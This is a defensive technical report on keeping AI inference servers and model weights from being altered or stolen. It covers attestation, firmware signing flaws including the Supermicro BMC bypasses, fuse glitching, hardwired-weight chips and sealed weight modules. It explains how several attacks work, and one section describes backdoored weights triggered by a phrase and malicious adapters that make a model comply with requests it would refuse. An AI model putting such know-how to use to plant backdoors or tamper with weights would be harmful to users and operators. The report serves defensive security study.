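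The planted files survived a restart of the server's ordinary programs. Attestation appeared to cover the approved software but not the files on the data volume, so an altered server could pass the same checks as a clean one. A full reboot would probably have removed the files, because the Secure Enclave would have generated a new key. But if the server had then fetched the same archive, it would have been altered again.

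According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the attacker needed a privileged position on the network to exploit the flaw, which Apple has fixed. The researcher tested it only in Apple's security research environment, so there is no evidence of an attack on real users. But the case shows that a server that is stateless across reboots can still carry an attacker's changes through part of its start-up.

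Apple's "stateless" servers may now keep some data between requests. In 2024, Apple promised to delete a user's data once the server had returned its response. A later table of contents of Apple's security guide, recorded by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, lists an agent that keeps a connection open during a conversation and has "bounded cross-request state". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the original promise, since the server could keep the data in memory and delete it when the conversation ends. But an attacker who gets in during a conversation could read data from more than one request.

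### What can attestation get wrong?

A valid attestation identifies the software that a server started, but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. If the approved inference software has a bug that lets a malicious request take control, every server running it is vulnerable, yet still passes attestation and receives the key. NVIDIA lists application flaws among the risks that its design does not cover, along with a host operator shutting the machine down.

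The hardware's signing keys can also leak. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that extracted such keys from server processors. They placed a device between the processor and its memory modules and recovered the keys by observing the encrypted data that passed between the two. An attacker could use a stolen signing key to forge a statement and get a key service to send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

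These attacks need physical access to a server, special equipment and control of the host's software. Someone who can only break in over the network therefore couldn't carry them out, but a dishonest data-centre employee might. Depending on what the key service checks, an attacker might not need access to the operator's data centre, because they could extract a key from a genuine server they had bought and use it to pass off their own machine as genuine. The processor makers generally replied that their confidential-computing products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

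That reply is reasonable as a description of the products, but it means operators have to provide the missing protection themselves. A report by the research institute RAND, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends confidential computing for models with dangerous capabilities and also requires protection against physical attacks.

Apple's design assumes that some attackers will have physical access. For its own servers, Apple says it takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks the hardware again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The design also limits what an attacker gains by compromising one server. Users' devices encrypt each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it, and the system that chooses the group doesn't know who the user is, so an attacker can't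 easily direct a particular person's requests to a server they control.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone there. It also keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the service, and attestation of components that could leak user data must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A signing key from a single processor bought elsewhere should therefore not be enough to pass attestation. This is Apple's description of a service that was still being introduced, and Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

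### How long does loading take?

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes at least 80 seconds, and longer if the link runs below full speed or the network store cannot keep up.

The store is more likely to slow loading when many servers restart together, for instance after a power failure. A hundred servers need 100 TB in total. If the store can deliver 1,000 gigabits per second, enough for ten servers at full speed, loading all hundred takes more than 13 minutes.

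The transfer is only part of what engineers call a cold start. According to SIGARCH, preparing the accelerators is another important cause of delay. Software can bring the loading speed close to the hardware's limit, but it can't make the model smaller.

Checking adds time too. In Tinfoil's own tests of its product, dm-verity made reading complete models from fast local disks, with nothing already in memory, about 80% slower. At that rate, a read that took 80 seconds unchecked would take about 144 seconds. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to improve these reads by roughly 35%, which would cut the 144 seconds to between 94 and 107, depending on whether the figure refers to time or speed. Once the weights are in the accelerators' memory, dm-verity does not slow the model's answers.

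Building the tree of hashes takes longer, but the operator does it only once per model version. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the tree for Kimi K2, an open model of 554 GB.

These delays matter more the more often the server restarts. An 80-second transfer takes up about 0.1% of the server's time if it happens once a day and 2.2% if it happens once an hour. An operator might accept hourly restarts to remove intruders sooner. The delay is a bigger problem for services that start a server only when a request arrives, because the user has to wait for the whole cold start.

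An operator who finds the network too slow can keep the weights on a local disk and use dm-verity to check them. If the root hash comes from a measured source, an attacker can't get the server to load altered weights from that disk. A checked local disk therefore protects the weights file about as well as having no disk. Removing the disk still leaves a program with administrator rights one less place to store its own files.

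## Can the remaining firmware be protected from rewriting?

A server without disks still starts from firmware, which its maker must be able to update to fix flaws. Any protection therefore has to allow genuine updates while blocking an attacker's changes.

In 2018 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines for firmware security (SP 800-193). They cover blocking unauthorised changes (protection), finding changes that got through (detection) and restoring working firmware (recovery). According to the firmware company AMI, a server counts as "protected" when all its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, even if it can't fully repair itself. It counts as "recoverable" when those devices can detect corrupted firmware and restore it, and as "resilient" when they meet all the guidelines.

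The extent of protection depends on which devices count as critical. A manufacturer could protect the motherboard firmware and the BMC but not the power supply controllers, which Dell's inventory lists as writable.

### Four ways to limit who can write

Signed updates are the least strict protection. The software already running on a device checks the signature on new firmware and writes the firmware to flash only if the signature is valid. But the flash chip remains writable, so an attacker who controls the checking software, or finds another way to write to the chip, doesn't need a signature. This failure can be hard to notice because malware can fake updates, as the iLOBleed implant did.

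To recover, the device usually needs a second copy of its firmware. *Signed Recovery* describes how EDK II, an open-source base for PC start-up firmware, checks the signature on the recovery copy too. But the checking code and its list of trusted keys also come from flash, so an attacker who has rewritten that part of the flash can control the recovery too.

A separate protection chip can check the firmware without relying on software that an attacker may have altered. It typically sits between the flash and the BMC or processor. At power-on, it keeps the server from starting while it checks the firmware. Afterwards it allows reads but blocks writes to protected areas, so even an attacker with full control of the BMC can't change the BMC's start-up code. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* explains that many customers add such chips because processors' built-in protection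 is limited in scope.

The protection chip can still write to the flash, and it installs updates after checking their signatures. If it finds altered firmware, it can restore a good version from a reserve copy. But if the chip's own firmware has a flaw, the chip may approve altered firmware at every start, and the operator would see nothing wrong.

Physical write protection is stricter. Many flash chips have an input pin that can block writes to chosen areas, and a switch or jumper on the board can control it. A network command can't move the switch, so only someone who opens the server can unlock the chip. This works only if the switch alone controls the pin. If the BMC can also change the pin's voltage, an attacker who controls the BMC can unlock the flash.

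The most likely failure is that a technician unlocks the flash for an update and forgets to lock it again, since the server would still run as usual. If the locked firmware is faulty, the server can't repair it, and someone has to visit the machine. At 15 minutes per server, updating 1,000 servers would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Locking a whole chip is also impractical if the BMC keeps its settings and logs on it. An operator could instead lock only the first start-up code and the recovery copy, and rely on signatures for the rest.

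The strictest option is a device with no firmware flash. According to *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, some devices' firmware is stored with the motherboard's firmware, which loads it into the device. A device that gets all its firmware this way, and keeps it only in volatile memory, has nowhere to store a persistent implant. If all eight accelerators in a server worked this way, an operator cleaning the server would check one copy of the accelerator firmware instead of eight.

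However, the host now determines what the device runs, so an attacker who controls the host could send malicious firmware at every start. The device therefore still needs a signature check in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the check misses malicious firmware, cutting the device's power removes it, but the host may then send it again. If the host sends nothing, or only firmware that fails the check, the device doesn't work until someone repairs the host.

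### From ROM to checked firmware

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and solid-state disks. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that publishes it, names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners. The first code Caliptra runs is stored in mask ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip's wiring.

For a chip without firmware flash, the start goes roughly as follows. The first two steps come from CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*.

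1. A small control processor starts from its own ROM. It prepares the interface through which the firmware will arrive and switches Caliptra on.
2. The control processor reads the chip's fuses and copies their values to Caliptra. These values include a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys and the oldest firmware version that the chip may run.
3. The server sends the firmware, together with the public keys and the signatures.
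4. Caliptra's ROM computes the hash of the public keys and compares it with the hash from the fuses. An attacker who substituted their own key would fail here.
5. The ROM uses the keys to check the firmware's signatures, then compares its version number with the minimum from the fuses.
6. If everything matches, the ROM records a hash of the firmware for later attestation and runs it. This firmware then checks the rest of the chip's firmware.

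If a check fails, the chip doesn't run the firmware, and the server can reset the chip and send another copy. The design therefore covers all three of NIST's tasks, although recovery depends on the server having a good copy.

A mistake in the ROM is much harder to repair. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a partial solution in another open root-of-trust design, where the manufacturer can store small signed corrections in fuses, either at the factory or later. This lets the manufacturer repair chips already in use, but it also lets the fuses change what the supposedly unchangeable ROM code does.

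There seems to be no public confirmation that any current AI accelerator ships with Caliptra. Dark Reading (2024) reported that the first chips with it would appear in 2026. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, says it has built Caliptra into one of them. NVIDIA's DGX B200 has separate root-of-trust chips, but NVIDIA doesn't describe them as Caliptra.

Outsiders can read Caliptra's code, but they can check much less of what runs on an accelerator today. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined the security of NVIDIA's GPUs when the only open-source part of the system was a driver component that runs on the host. The paper could only offer reasoned guesses about how some of the other parts work.

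### A counter that only goes up

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* considers an attacker who controls the flash, the recovery interface or the server that supplies firmware over the network. This attacker can't forge new firmware, but can supply an old signed version with a known flaw and then exploit that flaw.

To prevent this, the manufacturer includes a security version number in each signed image, and the chip keeps the minimum acceptable number in fuses. The ROM compares the two before it runs the firmware.

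A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so a counter made of fuses cannot use ordinary binary. Counting from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would mean resetting a fuse. Its value can instead be the number of fuses set, a method NVIDIA uses on its platform for cars. With eight fuses, 00000111 means 3. Suppose version 3 of the firmware has a serious flaw that the manufacturer fixes in version 4. After the update, the chip sets one more fuse, giving 00001111, and from then on it rejects version 3 even though its signature is valid.

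CHIPS Alliance lists 128 fuse bits for Caliptra's firmware version. If each bit counts as one step, the manufacturer could raise the minimum version once a month for more than ten years. But it would probably do so only after a serious flaw, since operators can't then go back to the older firmware, even if the new one causes problems.

Who can set the fuses also matters. According to NVIDIA, it sets the fuses for its own firmware on its car platform on the production line, and software can't change them. This keeps attackers from changing them, but it also seems to prevent NVIDIA from raising the minimum on chips it has already sold. Car makers can raise the counter for their own firmware later.

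Caliptra's list of fuses also includes a single bit that turns off the version check. This could be useful during development, but setting that one fuse removes a protection.

### How altered firmware passed a signature check

Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on every firmware update, but researchers got past the check three times.

NVIDIA's security researchers found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Ivanov (2025) of Binarly, which sells firmware security software, then showed in *Broken Trust* that the fix was insufficient. His team's bypass is listed as CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products is listed as CVE-2025-6198.

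A firmware file for these BMCs contains several parts, including start-up code and an operating system, and a table that lists where each signed part is. The updater computes one hash over the parts listed in the table and checks it against the signature. The problem is that the table comes from the same file the updater is supposed to check.

Suppose a genuine file contains parts A, B and C, and the BMC always runs whatever is in B's usual place. An attacker copies the genuine B to an unused area of the file and puts malicious code in B's usual place. They then change the table so that it points to the copy of B instead of the original location. The updater hashes all the genuine parts, so the signature matches. But after the update the BMC runs the malicious code, which the hash didn't cover.

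Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes:

| Fix | What it added | What Binarly found |
|---|---|---|
| First, for CVE-2024-10237 | Limits on which parts the table could list, and where | The updater used the first table it found in the file, so the researchers could put their own before the genuine one (CVE-2025-7937) |
| Second, for CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | The table had to be in a fixed place and list an area that included its own position | A token entry satisfied the new rule without protecting the whole table (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007) |
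| Third, January 2026 | Stricter limits on where the signed parts can be, so that changing the table or the main parts changes the hash | No way around it |

The results on the X13SEM-F motherboard are especially worrying because Supermicro advertises a hardware root of trust for its BMC. Ivanov's team confirmed through a debugging connection that the board accepted and ran their altered operating-system kernel. The root of trust checked only the first start-up code, and nothing checked the kernel when the BMC started. In NIST's terms, protection failed during the update and detection failed at the next start. The researchers could also install older firmware, so the board had no effective protection against rollback.

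According to Ivanov, Supermicro's security team confirmed the flaws and issued fixes. Binarly had earlier found that some start-up checks used test keys, and Supermicro replied that additional checks authenticated the firmware with its production keys. That defence was reasonable only if those checks worked, and CVE-2025-6198 showed that they could fail.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the January fixes work, but had two reservations. First, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so signatures on the old, vulnerable firmware remain valid. The updater now blocks a rollback to those versions because their parts are in places that the new rules don't allow. This is less dependable than a counter in fuses, because a later change to the rules could let the old versions back in. Second, the new check on the X13SEM-F runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather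 than in the more protected environment that Supermicro used before, so an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

Binarly, which profits from interest in such flaws, advertised a conference talk about them by warning that attackers could reach other customers' data and models in AI data centres. It demonstrated the flaws on ordinary server motherboards and doesn't seem to have published a test on a GPU server. But the flaws themselves are not in doubt. In its public catalogue entry for CVE-2025-12006 (MITRE, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*), Supermicro describes the flaw as improper verification of a signature. In the same entry, CISA recorded no known exploitation as of January 2026.

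The Hacker News (2025) gives the September flaws severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, and Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* gives both of the later ones 7.2. The scores are probably not higher because the attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. That access may not be very hard to get, since many BMCs have weak passwords or flawed logins. An attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the altered file.

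A physical lock on the start-up code would have prevented an attacker from replacing that code remotely, regardless of the table's contents, but it wouldn't have protected an unlocked kernel. A separate protection chip would have helped only if it used its own list of what to check, because a chip that relied on the table in the file would have failed in the same way.

### Can an attacker rewrite the fuses?

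Caliptra's checks rely on the fuses, so an attacker who could change the fuses might be able to weaken the checks. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes an attack that changed fuses on NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in the A100 accelerator. A researcher known as Kate carried it out on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. The card uses the same chip, but NVIDIA disabled most of its memory and many of its processing units.

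Kate attached a small circuit board to the card and briefly disturbed the chip's power supply during startup, an attack called voltage fault injection. This caused an error in the circuit that controls the fuses, so it accepted changes it normally blocks. She used it to switch disabled memory and processing units back on. Researchers had already used this kind of attack against AMD's security processor.

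The evidence for the fuse changes is fairly strong. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that Kate's cards started with 8 or 10 GB of working memory, and that nine ended up with 80 GB and one with 64 GB. They also ran with 120 to 126 processing units instead of 70. Both outlets rely on Kate's account, although she says another researcher independently found the same flaw.

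The claim that the cards are faster than an A100 is much weaker. It comes from one benchmark, in which a modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, 18% more than the A100's figure of about 72.5 trillion. But the benchmark didn't use the tensor cores, the part of the chip designed for AI arithmetic. Tom's Hardware says the best card works with "the full feature set", while TechRadar says that Kate listed memory error correction as untested and that the fast link between GPUs doesn't fully work. TechRadar's account is more specific and probably closer to the truth. The speed hardly matters for firmware security, since a slow card with altered fuses would show the same weakness.

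Neither article reports that Kate changed a key hash or a version counter, so the attack did not defeat secure boot. Whether similar fuse changes could defeat it depends on the design. In a chip with Caliptra's fuses, an attacker who could set any fuse still couldn't reset one, so they couldn't lower the version counter. They could, however, raise it so far that the chip would reject all existing firmware and stop working for good.

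Replacing the key hash would be practically impossible too. About 192 of its 384 bits would normally be 1 already. The attacker would need a key whose hash also has a 1 in each of those places, and the chance that a random key fits is about 1 in 2¹⁹², or 1 in 6 × 10⁵⁷.

But the attacker could set the one bit that turns off the version check, then load old firmware with a valid signature and a known flaw. Kate argues that setting another fuse should only ever add restrictions to a chip, but on the GA100 it could remove them. Caliptra's bit for disabling the version check breaks the same rule, although nobody seems to have demonstrated this attack on a Caliptra chip.

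Kate's attack requires physical possession of the card. According to TechRadar, each card took between one and 48 hours and needed individual tuning, and a fuse set wrongly can't be reset. Someone who has only broken in over the network can't carry out the attack, but a dishonest technician or a seller of used accelerators could. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing, but NVIDIA can do little about chips it has already sold. Nobody seems to have tried the attack on newer accelerators such as the B200.

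Attackers can get past some protections on this generation of chips without physical access, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes an earlier tool that unlocks up to 64 GB of memory on the same card with software alone. The tool builds on research by Jon Pry, who found a way past a protection in the GPU's security processor. It works through altered drivers, so its effects probably disappear when the server restarts with the original drivers.

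### Remote and physical attackers

The table compares a remote attacker who has administrator rights on the host and the BMC with a physical attacker who can open the server and use a flash programmer, a cheap tool that writes directly to flash chips. The answers are inferences from how each protection works, because nobody seems to have tested all four protections on the same server.

| Protection | Does it stop the remote attacker? | Does it stop the physical attacker? |
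|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Only if the check has no flaw and there is no other route to the flash | No |
| Separate protection chip | Usually, unless the chip's own firmware or rules have a flaw | It may detect the change at the next start, but the attacker could remove or replace the chip |
| Physical write protection | Yes, for the locked areas | No, the attacker can move the switch |
| No firmware flash, with a signature check in ROM | Yes, as far as persistence on the device is concerned, but the host can still send old firmware if there is no version counter | A flash programmer is no help against the device, but a voltage fault might be |

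A physical lock on the first start-up code is the most dependable of these options against a remote attacker, because it doesn't rely on bug-free software. However, someone has to visit the server whenever that code needs a fix. For accelerators, a signature check in ROM and a version counter avoid those visits and leave no flash to clean.

None of the four reliably stops someone who can spend hours alone with the hardware. A check that starts from ROM and fuses still makes the attack much harder, since the attacker needs fault-injection equipment and tuning for each chip instead of a flash programmer. Operators who expect such attackers also have to control who handles the machines, as Apple does with its tamper switches and hardware inspections.

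## Can the weights be fixed in the chip or sealed inside it?

Even a server with locked firmware and a checked disk keeps its weights in memory that software can overwrite. One way to protect the weights is to build them into the chip's wiring, as the Canadian start-up Taalas has done, so that nobody can change them after manufacture. Another, so far only proposed, is to keep them rewritable but seal them inside a device with the processors that use them.

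### Weights in the wiring

Manufacturers build a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wires that connect them above. For each layer, a patterned plate called a mask determines where the material goes. In mask ROM, the pattern represents the data, so a connection at a certain point might mean 1 and a gap 0. Caliptra uses a little mask ROM for its first start-up code, but Taalas uses it for a whole language model.

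The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes Taalas's first chip, the HC1, which stores Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in mask ROM. The chip also has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory that loses its contents without power, to hold the key-value cache for each conversation and any adapters.

Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. If each weight takes one such transistor, the weights use about 8 billion of the chip's 53 billion transistors, or 15%. Taalas keeps the method secret, so outsiders can't check his claim.

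Taalas puts a different model on the chip by changing two of the metal layers and keeping the rest of the design. It claims a customer can go from finished weights to working cards in two months.

Taalas designed the HC1 for speed. A GPU spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from memory, which a chip can avoid if its weights are stored where the arithmetic happens. In Taalas's own tests, the HC1 produced about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, almost nine times as fast as a chip from its competitor Cerebras at the time, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In their interview with The Next Platform, Bajic and his colleague Paresh Kharya discuss speed, density and cost, but not security.

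An attacker with full control of the server still can't change any of the 8 billion weights, because software can't alter the chip's wiring. The operator also doesn't need to check the weights after a restart or load them over the network, which avoids the long transfers that slow down a stateless server.

Taalas now belongs to AMD, a much larger company that competes with NVIDIA in AI accelerators. AMD announced the agreement on 6 August 2026 and said it would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD gives performance and efficiency as its reasons, and it has not said which accelerators will use the technology or when.

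### Adapters can still change the answers

The HC1's answers depend on its adapters as well as its wiring. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input x, a list of 4,096 numbers, by a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million weights. A common type of adapter adds two much narrower tables, A with 16 rows and B with 16 columns, and the chip computes

y = Wx + B(Ax).

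The result is the same as if the weights were W + BA. A and B together have 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W, but their product BA has an entry for every weight in W. The adapter can therefore change all 16.8 million weights, although it can't change each one independently.

Developers use adapters to teach a model a writing style or a specialist subject. An attacker could train one that makes the model give false answers on some topic, or comply with requests it would normally refuse. This would not require any change to the wiring Taalas made.

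SRAM loses its contents when the power is cut, so the server has to load the adapter again from a disk or the network. The attacker therefore has a file to replace, as on an ordinary server, but a much smaller one. An adapter of this type for all the large tables in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at two bytes each. That would fit in a BMC's flash chip, which Dell's inventory lists as 8 GB. An attacker who controlled the BMC could keep a malicious adapter there and try to load it after every restart.

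A chip could reject any adapter without a valid signature. The check could run from ROM and use a version counter in fuses, as Caliptra's firmware check does. Taalas doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the HC1 does anything like this. A signature check wouldn't stop someone from corrupting the adapter after it loads, for instance by inducing errors in the SRAM.

ROMA, a 2025 research design for running models on phones and similar devices, divides memory in much the same way, with the base model in ROM and the adapters and conversation state in SRAM. Its designers argue that the base model is stable enough to fix permanently, while the adapters can change with new data. This makes ROMA easier to update than a fully fixed chip, but its ROM protects only the base model.

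### What if the chip has no rewritable memory?

In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) proposes a chip with no memory for adapters or anything else. The chip is meant for laptops and other consumer devices, but a server could use the same division of work.

In Li's design, each weight becomes a small circuit. An ordinary chip multiplies by 0.375 with a general multiplier, which works for any weight. But 0.375 is 1/4 + 1/8, and dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 just means shifting its digits, which requires only wires. The hardwired circuit shifts the input by two places and by three places, then adds the results. For an input of 16, it adds 4 and 2 to get 6. Li estimates that this circuit needs 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

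Nobody has manufactured the chip. Li estimated its size, energy use and cost with a computer model and tested small parts of the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. One test used a single artificial neuron with 64 multiplications. The ordinary version needed 1,425 of the FPGA's logic blocks and the hardwired version 788, a reduction by a factor of 1.81. The computer model had predicted a factor of 4.85 for a custom chip.

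Li also tried a small network with 16,384 multiplications. The ordinary version used 21% of the FPGA's logic blocks, but the hardwired version needed 321%, so it didn't fit. Li concludes that the design needs custom chips, which is probably right. But the result also shows a drawback of hardwiring, which needs a separate circuit for every weight, whereas an ordinary chip can reuse the same multiplier for many weights.

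The estimates of chip size are less convincing. Li gives 520 mm² for a model with 1.1 billion weights, but the paper's own calculation comes to 528 mm² for the weights alone and 850 mm² with wiring and control circuits. Li attributes the lower figure to "optimized synthesis" without showing how it saves so much. For a model with 7 billion weights, Li's estimates range from 3,680 mm² on eight chips to 7,885 mm² on eighteen. Li has also not yet tested whether a model keeps its accuracy in this form.

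Since the chip can't store anything, it relies on the host computer for much of the work:

1. The host converts the user's text into numbers and sends them to the chip.
2. In each layer, the chip multiplies its input by the hardwired weights and sends some of the results back.
3. The host combines these results with the earlier part of the conversation, a step called attention, and returns the outcome to the chip.
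4. After the last of the 32 layers, the chip sends the host a score for each of 32,000 possible tokens.
5. The host picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

An attacker who controls the host can therefore change the answer without changing any weights. Suppose a user asks whether an invoice is genuine, and the chip gives "No" the highest score. Malicious software on the host can pick "Yes" in step 5. The chip then continues the sentence from "Yes", because it has no record of the scores it gave. The attacker could also alter the attention results in step 3, which runs 32 times for every token. Li doesn't discuss this tampering, since the paper's threat model covers only the theft of weights.

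Even the protection against theft may be weaker than Li suggests. Li estimates that stealing the weights would cost more than $50,000, because a thief would have to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. But Li acknowledges that someone with physical access might instead work out the weights from the chip's power consumption.

But an attacker on the host could probably read some of the weights through the chip's normal connection. The host chooses the numbers that enter the first layer and sees the results from two of that layer's weight tables. If the host sends a single 1 and 4,095 zeros, the chip returns one row of each table. After 4,096 requests, with the 1 in a different position each time, the attacker would have both tables, about 34 million weights, without opening the chip. This is only 0.5% of a model with 7 billion weights, and the later layers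 would be harder to read because their inputs depend on the layers before them. Li's cost estimate leaves out this attack, which nobody seems to have tried.

The HC1 is less exposed to its host because it keeps the conversation state on the chip. But Taalas puts ten HC1 cards in an ordinary two-processor server, and every request and answer normally passes through that server. Malicious software on the server could change a question before it reaches the chip, or an answer before it reaches the user.

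### How many chips would a large model need?

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fills a chip of 815 mm², which is close to the largest that current equipment can print. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, with a total area of about 0.1 m².

Kharya told The Next Platform that the next generation of Taalas chips would hold 20 billion weights each, and that even a model with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". The table shows how many chips are needed just to hold the weights at each density.

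| Model | At the HC1's density (8 billion per chip) | At Taalas's planned density (20 billion per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) | 84 | 34 |
| A model with 1 trillion weights | 125 | 50 |
| A model with 3 trillion weights | 375 | 150 |

Kharya's estimate is about right for one trillion weights but too low for three trillion, unless the density improves again. The Next Platform guesses that Taalas needed around 35 cards for DeepSeek R1 in its performance comparison. That count fits the planned density rather than the HC1's. Taalas said it would have a leading large model running across several cards by the end of 2026.

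With ten cards per server, 125 chips would fill 13 servers. A single DGX B200 has 1,440 GB of GPU memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. Each of the 13 servers would have its own host processors, BMC and network card, giving an attacker more places to hide malicious firmware, even though the weights themselves would be safe. The planned density would reduce the 13 servers to five. If Taalas's speed claims are correct, each group of servers could serve far more users than one DGX B200, so a large operator might not need more servers overall.

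Spreading the model over many chips would also complicate manufacturing. Each chip would contain a different part of the model, so Taalas would need 125 different patterns for the two metal layers, and the operator would need spares of each chip. Retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, so a new version would probably require replacing all 125 chips.

Kharya says that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $5 million. This is a vendor's estimate, and it is unclear whether it covers models that need dozens of different chips.

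### A sealed module

A secure weight module would keep the weights in persistent storage that outsiders can't reach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes "specialized, tamper-resistant hardware modules to safeguard AI model weights against theft or misuse". The paper is a research agenda for the whole field of AI security, with authors from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations.

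Banks already protect their encryption keys with hardware security modules, which are smaller devices built on this principle. A bank's computer sends a payment to the device to be signed, and the device returns the signature without releasing the key. A secure weight module would likewise return the model's answer and keep the weights inside.

A key is only a few bytes long, though, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs powerful processors. A module that ran the whole model would probably need these parts:

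- persistent storage for the encrypted weights
- accelerators with their own memory
- a small control processor that starts from ROM, holds the decryption key and checks updates
- an interface that accepts requests and returns answers, with no command for reading the weights
- a casing with sensors that erase the key if someone opens it.

Confidential virtual machines provide some of this protection on hardware that companies can already buy. However, the 2025 attacks on their signing keys exploited the exposed connection between the processor and its memory. A sealed module would enclose that connection in its casing, so an attacker would have to get past the sensors to reach it.

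The narrow interface would slow the theft of weights even if an attacker exploited a flaw in the module's software and took it over. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 GB. Suppose the module can send out 10,000 tokens per second at about two bytes per token, or about 20 KB per second. An attacker who used all of that output for stolen weights would need about 289 days to copy the model. During that time the module would send users nothing useful, which the operator would surely notice. But an attacker who controlled 100 identical modules could copy a different part from each and finish in about three days, so the operator has to watch the total output as well as limit each module.

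The interface protects less against tampering, because a malicious request can be very short. A few kilobytes might be enough to exploit a flaw in the inference software and change the weights in the accelerators' memory. The designers could stop such a change from lasting by letting only the control processor write to the persistent storage. A restart would then restore the approved weights.

The host outside the module could still alter requests and answers, as it could with an HC1. Users could prevent this by exchanging encrypted messages directly with the module. But the module would then have to convert text into tokens and pick each output token itself, which means more software inside the sealed boundary and more possible flaws.

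The module would also be difficult to cool and repair. Its casing has to let out heat from the accelerators while keeping out probes. Even Taalas's ten-card server, which Taalas presents as economical, uses 2,500 watts. A technician can't open the casing to replace a failed memory chip without erasing the key, so the operator would probably have to replace the whole module.

There seems to be no public prototype that runs a large model, and Gekker and colleagues list the module as something to "design and build". In their ranking of possible AI security priorities by importance, the module came eighth and confidential computing, which covers confidential virtual machines, came fourth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities, where a public collection of security tools and guidance came first.

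The importance ranking averages experts' ratings, and 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities. Cost-effectiveness also accounts for how much effort a project needs and how much others are already doing about it. The experts may have thought the module too difficult, or that others were already working on it, but we can't tell which from the rank alone.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies. They disclose that several recommendations could increase the company's business, but their examples are testing, auditing, partnerships and standards, not the module. The conflict of interest therefore gives little reason to doubt the module's position. That position is still the judgement of a small group about a device that nobody has tested.

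### Who can repair a flawed model?

Hardwired weights can't be altered, even to correct a flaw. Suppose researchers discover that a model has a backdoor that makes it ignore its usual rules when a request contains a certain phrase. An attacker might have planted the backdoor through the training data before the chip was made. Every chip with that model would contain it, and no restart or reinstallation would remove it.

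Comparing the chip's answers with those of a trusted software copy would show whether the factory had used the right weights. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights, because the software copy would have it too.

Taalas estimates that producing corrected cards would take two months, and the operator would then have to install them. In the meantime, the operator could filter requests on the host or load an adapter that counteracts the backdoor. But malicious software on the host could switch off the filter, and the adapter memory might also accept a malicious adapter. An operator who removed that memory to keep attackers out would also lose the fastest way to repair the model.

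As a compromise, Li suggests hardwiring only part of each layer and keeping the other 30–40% of the weights in SRAM, where the operator could update them. Li estimates this would keep 70–80% of the energy savings. But it would give an attacker far more weights to rewrite than an adapter does.

With a secure weight module, the developer could sign corrected weights and install them in every module without replacing any hardware. But whoever controls the signing key could install altered weights just as easily. The signature check can also be faulty, as Supermicro's was.

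The module's designers could reduce these risks by requiring signatures from two separate organisations, so that one stolen key would not be enough. They could also use a version counter to block old weights with known flaws, but as with firmware, the operator then couldn't go back to an earlier version.

A secure weight module can erase its key before the operator discards it, which makes the stored weights unreadable, but a hardwired chip keeps its weights permanently, so anyone who buys or steals a discarded card can try to extract them. Extraction doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, but the risk might deter a company that keeps its weights secret from using hardwired chips.

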